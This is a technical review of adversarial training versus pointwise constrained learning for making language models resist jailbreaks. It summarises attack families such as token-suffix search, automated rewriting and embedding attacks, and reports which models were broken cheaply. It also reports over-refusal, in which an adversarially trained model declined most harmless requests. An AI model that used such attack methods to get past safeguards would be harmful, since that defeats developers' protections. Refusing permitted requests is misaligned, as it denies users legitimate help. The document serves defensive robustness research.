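# Min-max objectives versus pointwise constraints for making language models robust

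## Background: jailbreaks, adversarial training and constraints

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Developers train these models to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, but users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the person using the model, rather than somebody who hides instructions in a web page that the model later reads.

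Jailbreaks still work on some of the newest systems. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than 300 dollars, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the test. In results from November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that one attempt at chemical misuse succeeds at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, though an attacker can usually try more than once.

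The methods in this report change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas some other protections are filters that developers place around the model. Developers have two main ways to set up the problem. They can search for the most damaging input and train against it, which is the worst-case or min-max objective, or they can fix a limit in advance and require the model to meet it separately at every point of some set, which is a pointwise constraint. The choice attracted attention when *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs* (Rezkellah and Dakhmouche, 2025) reported that the pointwise version worked better and needed less computation. Both methods depend on what an attacker is free to change, which depends on how a model reads text.

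### Tokens, embeddings and perturbation sets

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2020) describes how the fragments come from a vocabulary of fixed size. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called its embedding. The lookup $E$ maps a token $v$ to a point $E(v)$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, so a prompt of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ points. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic. A small change to one of the vectors shifts the output probabilities slightly, and calculus gives the direction of change that makes a particular answer more likely.

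Text itself cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so an attacker who edits text has to choose among separate candidates, and their number grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to append 20 tokens. Practical attacks use the gradient to guess which token swaps will help, then run the model on those candidates to check. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that the best-known search of this kind takes 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, using an A100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, attacking a thousand prompts once would take a single processor about two weeks, and adversarial training needs fresh attacks repeatedly because the weights keep changing.

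Researchers describe the attacker's freedom by a perturbation set: the collection of changes to an input that the attacker may make. In work on images the set is usually a small ball around the picture, so that no pixel moves by more than a fixed amount and a person sees no difference. For language models, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, contrast two sets. With $V$ for the vocabulary, they can be written as

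$$T_{\text{suffix}}(x) = \{\delta : \delta \in V^m\}, \qquad T_{\text{emb}}(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } i\}.$$

The suffix set contains every string of $m$ tokens that an attacker could append to the prompt $x$. The embedding set keeps the words unchanged but lets the attacker shift each token's vector by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. Because the embedding set is continuous, gradient methods can search it in a few steps. However, a shifted vector generally matches no real token, so an attacker couldn't type the result into a chat window.

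The perturbation sets used in adversarial training, for both images and jailbreaks, cover only some of the inputs an attacker could use, so a model can be robust over its whole set and still fail on an input outside it. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the image literature studies bounded changes that preserve the meaning of the input, whereas a jailbreaker may submit any text. In their account, training against image perturbations makes a network smoother, and training against jailbreaks restricts what it outputs. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, adds that image methods are hard to carry over because a language model generates its answer token by token, with each token feeding into the next prediction.

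### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the desired one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

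In this formula, $x$ is an input, $y$ the desired output, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The inner maximization finds the change $\delta$ in the perturbation set $T(x)$ that gives the highest loss at the current weights. This inner search is the same task that an attacker faces. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst losses over the data $D$, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that average. In practice, training alternates between the two steps. It attacks a batch of examples, updates the weights on the attacked versions, then repeats the process on the next batch, using the updated model.

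For images, the usual inner search is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. For language models, the search normally has a specific target. Xhonneux and colleagues look for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer most likely, then train the model to refuse despite it. Some papers write the problem as max-min, choosing weights that maximise the lowest loss an attacker can achieve on a harmful answer. This is the same idea with the sign of the loss reversed.

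The min-max formulation is appealing because a good solution would come with a guarantee. If the maximum loss at some input is small, no allowed perturbation of that input can fool the model. But a search returns only the worst perturbation it finds, and a better attacker might find a worse one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggested that gradient methods were getting close to the true maximum. Those experiments used classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so they don't show that a search through $10^{90}$ strings of tokens would also get close.

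The guarantee is also limited because the min-max objective takes the worst case over perturbations but averages over the data. A model can therefore have a low average worst-case loss and still be highly vulnerable to attack on a few prompts, which matters for the comparison with pointwise constraints.

### The constrained problem

Constrained learning separates what a developer wants as much of as possible from what the developer insists on. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, give the general form:

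$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{D_0}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D_i}\big[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \le c_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

The model is $f_\theta$. The first loss, $\ell_0$, is the objective, such as the quality of answers to ordinary questions. Each other loss $\ell_i$ represents a requirement, such as refusing harmful requests, and has its own data $D_i$ and limit $c_i$.

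A common shortcut is to add the requirement to the objective as a penalty with a fixed weight. Chamon and colleagues object that choosing the weight takes trial and error, and that the resulting model may not satisfy the requirement. Constrained methods instead adjust this non-negative weight, called the constraint's multiplier, during training. It rises while the model violates the limit and can fall once the model meets it. A constrained problem may have no solution, because there may be no model parameters that satisfy all the limits together. The min-max objective sets no threshold, so training always ends in some compromise, though it may be a poor one.

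The limits in the formula above are average constraints. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, replace them with pointwise ones:

$$\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y) \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for (almost) every } (x,y) \text{ in } D_i.$$

Suppose the limit on the probability of a harmful answer is 5%, and there are 100 harmful prompts. A model that always complies with four of them and never with the other 96 has an average of 4%, so it satisfies the average constraint but violates the pointwise constraint at four prompts. Those four are the tail, the small share of inputs with the largest violations, and an attacker will look for them. In the algorithm, pointwise constraints use one multiplier for each training example, while an average constraint uses a single multiplier for the whole dataset.

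The meaning of "point" varies between methods. For Hounie and colleagues it is a training prompt; in other work it may be a perturbation or a concept the model must avoid. A constraint on every training prompt does not by itself cover reworded versions of those prompts, whereas a worst-case objective at least searches the neighbourhood of each one. A comparison of the two approaches therefore has to consider the sets they protect as well as the mathematics.

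### Measuring attacks and usefulness

The standard measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output. For $N$ attack prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ aimed at a behaviour $y$, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Lower is better for the defender.

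The measured attack success rate depends a good deal on the judge, which decides whether each attack succeeded. Earlier work often searched the answer for stock phrases of refusal, which goes wrong when a model apologises and then complies. On answers labelled by people, this method matched the human labels 70% of the time, against 93% for a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained as a judge. Their judge counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the prompt requests, even if the attempt is incompetent. They also found that the length of the answer being judged could change the success rate measured by phrase matching by up to 30%. Success rates from papers with different judges or settings are therefore hard to compare.

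HarmBench, the benchmark that came out of this work, was an attempt to standardise the measurement. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only, across areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. The first evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. No model withstood every attack and no attack broke every model, so an ASR means little without the name of the attack. Three families recur in the experiments on training objectives:

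- Token-suffix search appends a string of tokens, often gibberish, that an optimiser has chosen to make compliance more likely. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard example and the 20-minute search mentioned above.
- Automated rewriting uses a second language model to rephrase the request until the target complies. PAIR and TAP work this way. AutoDAN, a close relative, evolves prompts that people wrote by hand.
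- Embedding attacks skip the text and shift the vectors inside the model, so they require access to the weights.

ASR alone is not enough to rank defences. A model that answers every prompt with "Sorry, I can't do that" gets a 0 from the judge each time, so its ASR is a perfect 0%, but it is useless. Comparisons must therefore also measure utility, meaning performance on ordinary, harmless requests, and in particular over-refusal, meaning refusal of those requests. Hounie and colleagues address over-refusal during training by setting a maximum probability of refusal on each harmless prompt, alongside a minimum on each harmful one.

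Worst-case training can produce a model that fails to answer many harmless requests, even when it scores close to a comparable model on a general benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to demonstrate R2D2, a form of worst-case training with GCG as the inner search. They reported a score of 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, against 6.5 for a comparable model, and concluded that general performance had survived. Xhonneux and colleagues later gave the R2D2 model 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", phrased as commands in the style of HarmBench's harmful ones. The model answered 42.5% of them. In their attack tests, the attack success rate against the model was 0% for GCG and 60% for PAIR.

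A conventional utility test had not revealed the problem. The R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, slightly above the 60.3% of Zephyr-7B, a similar model without adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the test's format. Evaluators usually run MMLU without the markers that identify the input as a conversation, and the model's refusals appeared when those markers were present. A utility score is informative only if the model runs under the same conditions as in the attack test. Public scoreboards have begun to combine the two measurements. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

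The comparison must also hold computing time equal, both for training and for attacks. Otherwise, a defence may look better because its developers used more computing time for training, or because its testers gave the attack too little. The question is which objective, under equal conditions, leaves a model harder to attack and still useful.

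## How the two objectives are related mathematically

A min-max objective and a pointwise constraint both control the largest loss in some set. A little algebra connects them and shows what could make them differ in robustness or in the compute they need.

### The epigraph form

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ has a safety loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ at each point $i$ of a set. The points could be prompts, perturbations or forbidden concepts. Then

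$$\max_i \ell_i(\theta) \le \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \ell_i(\theta) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The largest loss is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when every loss is at most $\varepsilon$, because the largest loss is one of the losses and no loss exceeds it. This argument does not depend on the shape of the losses, so it holds for any neural network.

The same reasoning turns a min-max problem into a constrained one. Introduce a new variable $t$ as a ceiling on the losses:

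$$\min_\theta \max_i \ell_i(\theta) \;=\; \min_{\theta,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_i(\theta) \le t \ \text{ for every } i.$$

For any weights $\theta$, the smallest upper bound $t$ on the losses is the largest loss, so minimizing this bound over all weights solves the original min-max problem. Mathematicians call this the epigraph form because the pair $(\theta, t)$ must lie in the epigraph of the largest loss as a function of $\theta$, which is the region on and above its graph.

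A min-max objective is equivalent to a problem with pointwise constraints in which the limit on the loss is itself minimised. In the usual pointwise problem, the developer fixes the limit at $\varepsilon$ and minimises another quantity, such as the loss on ordinary requests. The min-max value is the tightest limit that any weights can meet, so the pointwise problem has no solution if $\varepsilon$ is below it. Setting $\varepsilon$ above the min-max value leaves some room to improve utility.

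### An example with three prompts

Take a model with a single weight $\theta$. Its cost on ordinary requests is $\theta^2$, so it is most useful at $\theta = 0$. Its safety losses on three harmful prompts are $(\theta-1)^2$, $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-3)^2$, so the third prompt calls for a much larger change than the other two. Four ways of training give these results:

| Training problem | $\theta$ | Ordinary cost | Safety losses |
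|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the worst loss | 2 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Minimise cost, average loss at most 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 6.25 |
| Minimise cost, every loss at most 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 2.25 |
| Minimise cost plus the worst loss | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 2.25 |

The third loss is the largest below $\theta = 2$, and it falls as $\theta$ rises. Above 2, the other two losses are larger and rise with $\theta$. Pure min-max training therefore stops at $\theta = 2$, where all three losses equal 1. Its objective does not include the ordinary cost, which is 4 at that point, the highest in the table.

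The average of the three losses is $(3\theta^2 - 10\theta + 11)/3$, which is at most 2.25 for $\theta$ between 0.5 and about 2.83. Within this range, the objective is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$. The average loss there equals the limit of 2.25, but the loss on the third prompt is 6.25, nearly three times the limit.

With pointwise constraints, the limits on the first two prompts hold for $\theta$ between −0.5 and 2.5, and the limit on the third holds between 1.5 and 4.5. All three hold from 1.5 to 2.5, and within that range the objective is lowest at 1.5. If the developer lowers the limit to 0.81, the first two prompts require $\theta \le 1.9$ and the third requires $\theta \ge 2.1$, so no $\theta$ satisfies all three. The same is true for every limit below 1.

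Minimising the sum of the ordinary cost and the worst loss gives $\theta = 1.5$ again. Minimising the worst loss with the cost capped at 2.25 also gives $\theta = 1.5$. A study that includes a utility term in only one of the methods would therefore find a difference between them even if constraints had no advantage over minimising the worst loss.

### Multipliers

To solve a constrained problem, training usually combines the objective and the constraints in one formula, the Lagrangian, which Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Duality*, describe as a weighted sum of the two. For the three prompts it is

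$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = \theta^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \lambda_i\big(\ell_i(\theta) - 2.25\big), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are the multipliers. At the solution, any constraint whose loss is below its limit has a multiplier of zero, and the slope of the Lagrangian in $\theta$ is zero. At $\theta = 1.5$ the first two losses are well under the limit, so $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0$. The slope is $2\theta + 2\lambda_3(\theta - 3) = 3 - 3\lambda_3$, and setting it to zero gives $\lambda_3 = 1$.

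A multiplier also gives the rate at which the ordinary loss falls as the corresponding limit is relaxed. Relaxing the third prompt's limit from 2.25 to 2.35 lowers the ordinary loss by about 0.1, which is the multiplier times the change. Relaxing either of the other limits does not lower it. The average constraint has a single multiplier of 3/7, so it puts a weight of 1/7 on every prompt, easy or hard.

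Training can find these values even if we don't know in advance which prompt is difficult. The multipliers all start at zero, so the best $\theta$ is 0, where the third loss is 9 and exceeds its limit by 6.75. Raising $\lambda_3$ by a tenth of the violation, to 0.675, moves the minimum of the Lagrangian to about $\theta = 1.21$. The third loss falls to 3.21, which is still too high, so $\lambda_3$ rises to 0.77 and $\theta$ to 1.31. Further rounds approach $\lambda_3 = 1$ and $\theta = 1.5$, while the other two multipliers stay at zero.

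The multipliers also explain why the last two rows of the table agree. In epigraph form, minimising the cost plus $w$ times the worst loss means minimising $\theta^2 + wt$ with every loss at most $t$. The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $t$ is $w - \sum_i \lambda_i$, which must be zero, so the multipliers add up to $w$. They add up to 1 when the limit is 2.25, which matches a weight of 1 on the worst loss. A stricter limit of 1.44 would match a weight of 1.5. A worst-case penalty divides a fixed total weight among the points. With fixed limits, the total grows until the model meets them, or without end if they are impossible to meet.

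*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the developer sees only a sample of the points at which a limit must hold. In its account, the multiplier at a point is the point's effect on the best achievable objective, divided by how often the point occurs in the data. A rare but demanding point therefore has a large multiplier. Distributional reweighting, discussed later, also uses weights that favour the hardest cases.

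Their simplest example shows why rare points are a problem. It minimises $(\theta-1)^2$ subject to $\theta \le x$ for almost every $x$ drawn from a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The correct solution is $\theta = 0$. A learner with $N$ samples can only enforce the constraint at those samples, so it sets $\theta$ to the smallest one, and its error equals that value. If the draws are uniform, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. If values near zero are extremely rare, it shrinks like $1/\log N$, so going from a thousand samples to a million only halves it. Similarly, a model can meet its limit on every prompt in a safety training set and still exceed it on a rare kind of request that the set lacks.

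One remedy is to cap the multipliers. Boero and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to letting losses exceed their limits, with a fixed penalty per unit of excess. With a cap of 0.5 in the three-prompt problem, $\theta$ settles at 1 and the third loss is 4 instead of 2.25. The researchers tested a cap on a network that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding task. Most training examples came from the MBPP benchmark and relatively few from HumanEval. Compared with training on the average loss, the capped method raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%. This result supports the theory's prediction about rare examples, though the experiment involved no attacker.

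### Worst perturbation or worst prompt

"Worst case" can refer to the worst perturbation of a prompt, the worst prompt in the training set, or both. Standard adversarial training takes the worst case only over perturbations and averages over prompts. In epigraph form, each prompt has its own ceiling $t_i$ on the loss, and training lowers the average ceiling. If the objective also took the worst case over prompts, they would all share one ceiling.

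In the three-prompt example, suppose each loss is already measured at the worst perturbation of its prompt. Minimising the average of the three, as standard adversarial training does, gives $\theta \approx 1.67$ and a loss of 1.78 on the third prompt, whereas min-max over the prompts gives a loss of 1 there. Standard adversarial training can therefore leave a few prompts with high losses, as an average constraint can, even when the inner search is perfect.

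The table groups several methods by these two choices and lists which quantity, if any, has a fixed limit. For example, *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) combines adversarial training with a limit on the clean loss (the loss on unperturbed inputs).

| Method | Over perturbations | Over training prompts | Quantity with a fixed limit |
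|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No search | Average | None |
| Average constraint | No search | Average | Mean safety loss |
| Hounie and colleagues | No search | Every prompt | Loss on each prompt |
| Standard adversarial training, including R2D2 | Worst case | Average | None |
| Robey and colleagues | Worst case | Average | Mean clean loss |
| Rezkellah and Dakhmouche, max-min | Worst case over all prompts | Covered by the same search | Size of the weight change |
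| Rezkellah and Dakhmouche, pointwise | No search | One jailbreak prompt at a time | Distance from each forbidden concept |

Rezkellah and Dakhmouche's two methods swap the objective and the constraint. Their max-min version caps the change to the weights and makes harmful output as unlikely as possible on the worst prompt. Their pointwise version minimises the change to the weights while keeping the model's internal activations a fixed distance from each forbidden concept. If both used the same set and the same measure of harm, they would give the same trade-off between safety and the size of the change, as the cap and the loss limit did in the three-prompt example. But they differ in both, so a difference between their results is weak evidence about max-min objectives in general.

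### Semi-infinite constrained learning

Robey and colleagues applied the epigraph form to adversarial training itself. Their formulation is

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[t(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) \le t(x,y) \ \text{ for almost every } (x,\delta,y),$$

with $\delta$ ranging over a perturbation set $\Delta$. The name "semi-infinite" comes from optimisation problems with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. Here a finite training set needs one ceiling for each example, but each ceiling has to cover every perturbation in a continuous set.

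Their Proposition 3.1 replaces the search for one worst perturbation with a search for a probability distribution over perturbations. The proof below holds the weights fixed.

1. Assign a multiplier $\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y) \ge 0$ to each combination of example and perturbation, and form the Lagrangian.
2. Collect the terms that contain the ceiling. With $p(x,y)$ for the density of the data, they are
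$$\int t(x,y)\Big[p(x,y) - \int_\Delta \bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\,d\delta\Big]\,dx\,dy.$$
3. The ceiling can be any number, so unless the bracket is zero, some choice of $t$ sends this expression to minus infinity. The multipliers belonging to an example must therefore add up to that example's density in the data.
4. Divide by that density. The result, $\lambda(\delta \mid x,y) = \bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)/p(x,y)$, is non-negative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability density over perturbations.
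5. Only the expected loss under this density remains, and the inner problem becomes
$$\max_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\delta|x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

With the weights fixed, the problem is linear in the ceiling, so the shape of the network causes no problem at this step. The result is also intuitive, because an average over perturbations cannot exceed the maximum and approaches it as the distribution concentrates on the worst perturbations. However, a density cannot put all its probability on one point, so if a single perturbation is the worst, densities come arbitrarily close to the maximum without reaching it. Token suffixes form a finite set, so a distribution can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on the worst string.

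Proposition 3.2 gives a formula for the best distribution. Because the distribution for one example does not restrict the distribution for another, the proof can treat each example separately. It then adds a cap on $\int_\Delta \lambda^2\,d\delta$, which limits how concentrated the density can be. The capped problem has a linear objective and convex constraints, so multipliers solve it exactly. With one multiplier for the cap and another, $\mu$, for the requirement that the density integrate to 1, the solution is

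$$\lambda^\star(\delta \mid x,y) = \left[\frac{\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) - \mu}{\gamma}\right]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is proportional to the cap's multiplier. The number $\mu$ acts as a waterline. Perturbations with a loss below it get no probability, and those above it get probability in proportion to the excess. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the waterline rises to the maximum loss and the distribution closes in on the worst perturbation.

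The cap can keep the average loss below the true maximum. For example, suppose the perturbation is a number between 0 and 1 and the loss equals that number, so the true maximum is 1. The average loss under the formula is 2/3 with the waterline at 0 and about 0.97 with the waterline at 0.9. The formula solves the capped problem exactly, but it approximates the worst case closely only when the distribution is concentrated.

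The full method also limits the clean loss. It minimises the expected worst-case loss subject to $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] \le \rho$, where the developer chooses $\rho$. The training algorithm, DALE, repeats three steps. First it samples a perturbation of each example with a noisy version of projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method of searching for worst-case perturbations of images. Next it updates the model's parameters to reduce a weighted sum of the perturbed loss and the clean loss. Finally it raises the weight on the clean loss if that loss exceeds $\rho$, and lowers it otherwise. To avoid finding $\mu$ and $\gamma$, the sampler sets the waterline to zero, which is the loosest approximation in the calculation above.

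Robey and colleagues tested DALE on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. They compared it with methods including TRADES, which balances clean and robust performance with a fixed penalty weight.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
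| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% | 28 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% | 422 |
| DALE, $\rho = 0.8$ | 85.0% | 50.1% | 423 |
| DALE, $\rho = 1.1$ | 82.1% | 51.7% | 421 |

When $\rho$ was 0.8, DALE had higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under attack than PGD and TRADES, but the margins over PGD were one or two percentage points. In a separate sweep in the same paper, clean accuracy at that setting was 83.8%, so some of the difference may be noise. Tightening the limit on clean loss to $\rho = 0.1$ removed most of the robustness, with clean accuracy at 93.0% and accuracy under attack at 1.5%.

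The evidence that the adjustable multiplier caused the gain is mixed. When Robey and colleagues fixed the weight on the clean loss at 0.1, the model reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 49.5% under attack, compared with 86.0% and 48.4% for the adaptive version with $\rho = 0.5$. Adaptive runs with looser limits reached higher robustness. Robustness was still rising as the fixed weight fell, but they tried no weight below 0.1. The adaptive method's clearer benefit is that a developer can state an acceptable clean loss instead of guessing a penalty weight.

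These results are from 2021 on small image classifiers, and the attack used in testing closely resembled the search used in training. The work is the first chapter of Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). The last part of the thesis is about language models and covers the jailbreak attack PAIR, a randomised defence called SmoothLLM and a benchmark.

### Why constraints over all perturbations still need a search

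Writing a maximum as a set of constraints does not make it easier to compute. To confirm that the loss stays under its limit for every perturbation, a developer must confirm that the largest loss does, and finding the largest loss is the inner search of the min-max objective. If one perturbation in a billion exceeds the limit, a thousand random trials will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker using gradients may find it quickly.

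The constraints' multipliers don't avoid the problem either, because a multiplier rises only after a violation has been found. DALE has an explicit formula for the distribution of perturbations, but drawing samples from it takes repeated gradient steps through the network. As a result, training with DALE took 15 times as long as ordinary training and about one and a half times as long as PGD. DALE's accuracy under attack also rose with the number of steps per update, from 39.0% with one step to 50.7% with five and 51.4% with twenty.

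For some simple models, the worst case can be computed without a search. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weight vector $w$, the largest increase from a perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon\|w\|$. Language models have no comparable formula.

Pointwise constraints save computing time when there are few enough points to check one by one, as with training prompts or a list of forbidden concepts. They save time because they protect a smaller set, and experiments are needed to test whether that protection extends to the inputs an attacker would try.

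### What non-convexity does to duality

The equivalence between a maximum and a set of limits holds for every model, but the link between limits and multipliers holds less generally. For fixed nonnegative multipliers $\lambda$, let $g(\lambda)$ be the lowest value of the Lagrangian over all weights. Any model that meets the limits has a Lagrangian no higher than its objective, because each constraint term is zero or negative. Therefore $g(\lambda)$ is a lower bound on the best achievable objective, $P^\star$ (Stanford lecture notes on convex optimisation). The highest such bound, $D^\star$, is the value of the dual problem. The inequality $D^\star \le P^\star$ is called weak duality, and the difference $P^\star - D^\star$ is the duality gap.

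The three-prompt problem is convex, meaning that its losses are bowl-shaped and its allowed values of $\theta$ form an unbroken range. With $\lambda_3 = 1$, the minimum of the Lagrangian is $4.5 - 2.25 = 2.25$, which equals the objective value of the constrained solution. The duality gap is therefore zero, and minimising the Lagrangian gives the constrained solution.

Neural networks are not convex in their weights, so the gap can be positive. Suppose training can reach only three models, each with an ordinary loss and a single safety loss, and the safety loss must not exceed 6.

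| Model | Ordinary cost | Safety loss | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | $3\lambda$ |
| B | 3 | 5 | $3-\lambda$ |
| C | 4 | 1 | $4-5\lambda$ |

Model B solves the constrained problem because it has the lowest objective value of the models that meet the limit. But A has the lowest Lagrangian for every multiplier below 0.5, and C has the lowest for every multiplier above it, so minimizing the Lagrangian never yields B. The best lower bound is 1.5, at $\lambda = 0.5$, while the true optimum is 3. A fixed penalty also fails to yield B, which illustrates the warning from Chamon and colleagues that there may be no penalty weights that yield the constrained solution.

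At $\lambda = 0.5$, A and C tie. A system that used A 5/8 of the time and C 3/8 of the time would have an average safety loss of exactly 6 and an average cost of 1.5, which is the dual value. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) describes this as a general obstruction: without convexity, the multipliers determine only a weighted average of constraint values across several models, not the values for the single model that training returns. Some earlier methods therefore return a random mixture of models. Mixtures work poorly against jailbreaks, because an attacker who can retry will soon reach model A.

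Rahimi and colleagues also show that the obstruction disappears if the dual function is smooth at the best multiplier. In the example, $g(\lambda)$ instead has a sharp corner at 0.5. Their theorem concerns kernel methods, which are older and mathematically simpler than neural networks.

Large networks may suffer less than the example suggests. Chamon and colleagues prove that for average constraints the gap vanishes over a sufficiently rich class of functions, even with some non-convex losses. For an actual network they show that

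$$P^\star - (1 + \|\tilde\mu\|_1)\,M\nu \;\le\; D^\star \;\le\; P^\star.$$

Here $M$ measures how steeply the losses can change, $\nu$ is the error with which the network can imitate a blend of other networks, and $\|\tilde\mu\|_1$ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly stricter version of the problem. The gap is smaller for more flexible networks and larger for limits that are harder to meet. The result for non-convex losses assumes that no single input has positive probability, which is false for text. One can instead assume that the losses are convex in the model's outputs, as the negative log-probability of a fixed answer is.

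Boero and colleagues obtain a similar bound for pointwise constraints, but it requires the network to imitate the blend closely at almost every input, not only on average. They prove that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian nearly satisfies the limits, but point out that others may not. Training might return any of these minimisers.

Developers use multipliers despite these weaknesses because the alternatives are also difficult. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) notes that non-convexity hinders methods that project a model back onto the set of permitted solutions or use barriers to keep it there. Hounie and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for violations and can close the gap in a wider range of non-convex problems. With either form, the model may still violate its limits after the multipliers stop changing, so the developer has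 to measure the final model's losses, and must do so at each point if the constraint is pointwise.

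## A direct comparison: max-min and pointwise edits to a model's weights

Rezkellah and Dakhmouche tried a worst-case objective and a pointwise constraint on the same language models. They wanted a method that used little compute for resisting jailbreaks and for unlearning, which means stopping a model from producing certain words or information. Their methods slightly change the weights of an already trained model, which avoids a long round of training, and they need no separate classifier to recognise harmful text. In their abstract, they call it surprising that the pointwise method, the simplest they tried, performed best.

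### Three ways to choose the change

Write $\theta$ for the original weights and $\delta$ for the change. One method, called Towards Safer Regions, makes refusal more likely on a given jailbreak prompt $x$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; -\log \sum_{k\in K_{\text{safe}}} p_k(x;\theta+\delta).$$

In this formula, $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ under the edited model, and $K_{\text{safe}}$ contains tokens from phrases such as "I cannot" and "inappropriate". If these tokens have a total probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and raising it to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.22. The cap $\varepsilon$ keeps the edited model close to the original. The method needs no examples of harmful answers, but its loss rewards refusal words, which may appear in other answers. If the set includes "I", for example, the loss also rewards the first word of "I can help with that".

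The max-min method, Away from Risky Regions, uses a set $K_{\text{harm}}$ of tokens associated with going along with harmful instructions:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\; -\log \sum_{k\in K_{\text{harm}}} p_k(x;\theta+\delta).$$

The inner minimisation finds the prompt that makes these tokens most likely, and the outer maximisation chooses the change to the weights that makes them as unlikely as possible on that prompt. The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains all prompts, far too many to search token by token. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche therefore replace it with a continuous set, using a technique from *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024).

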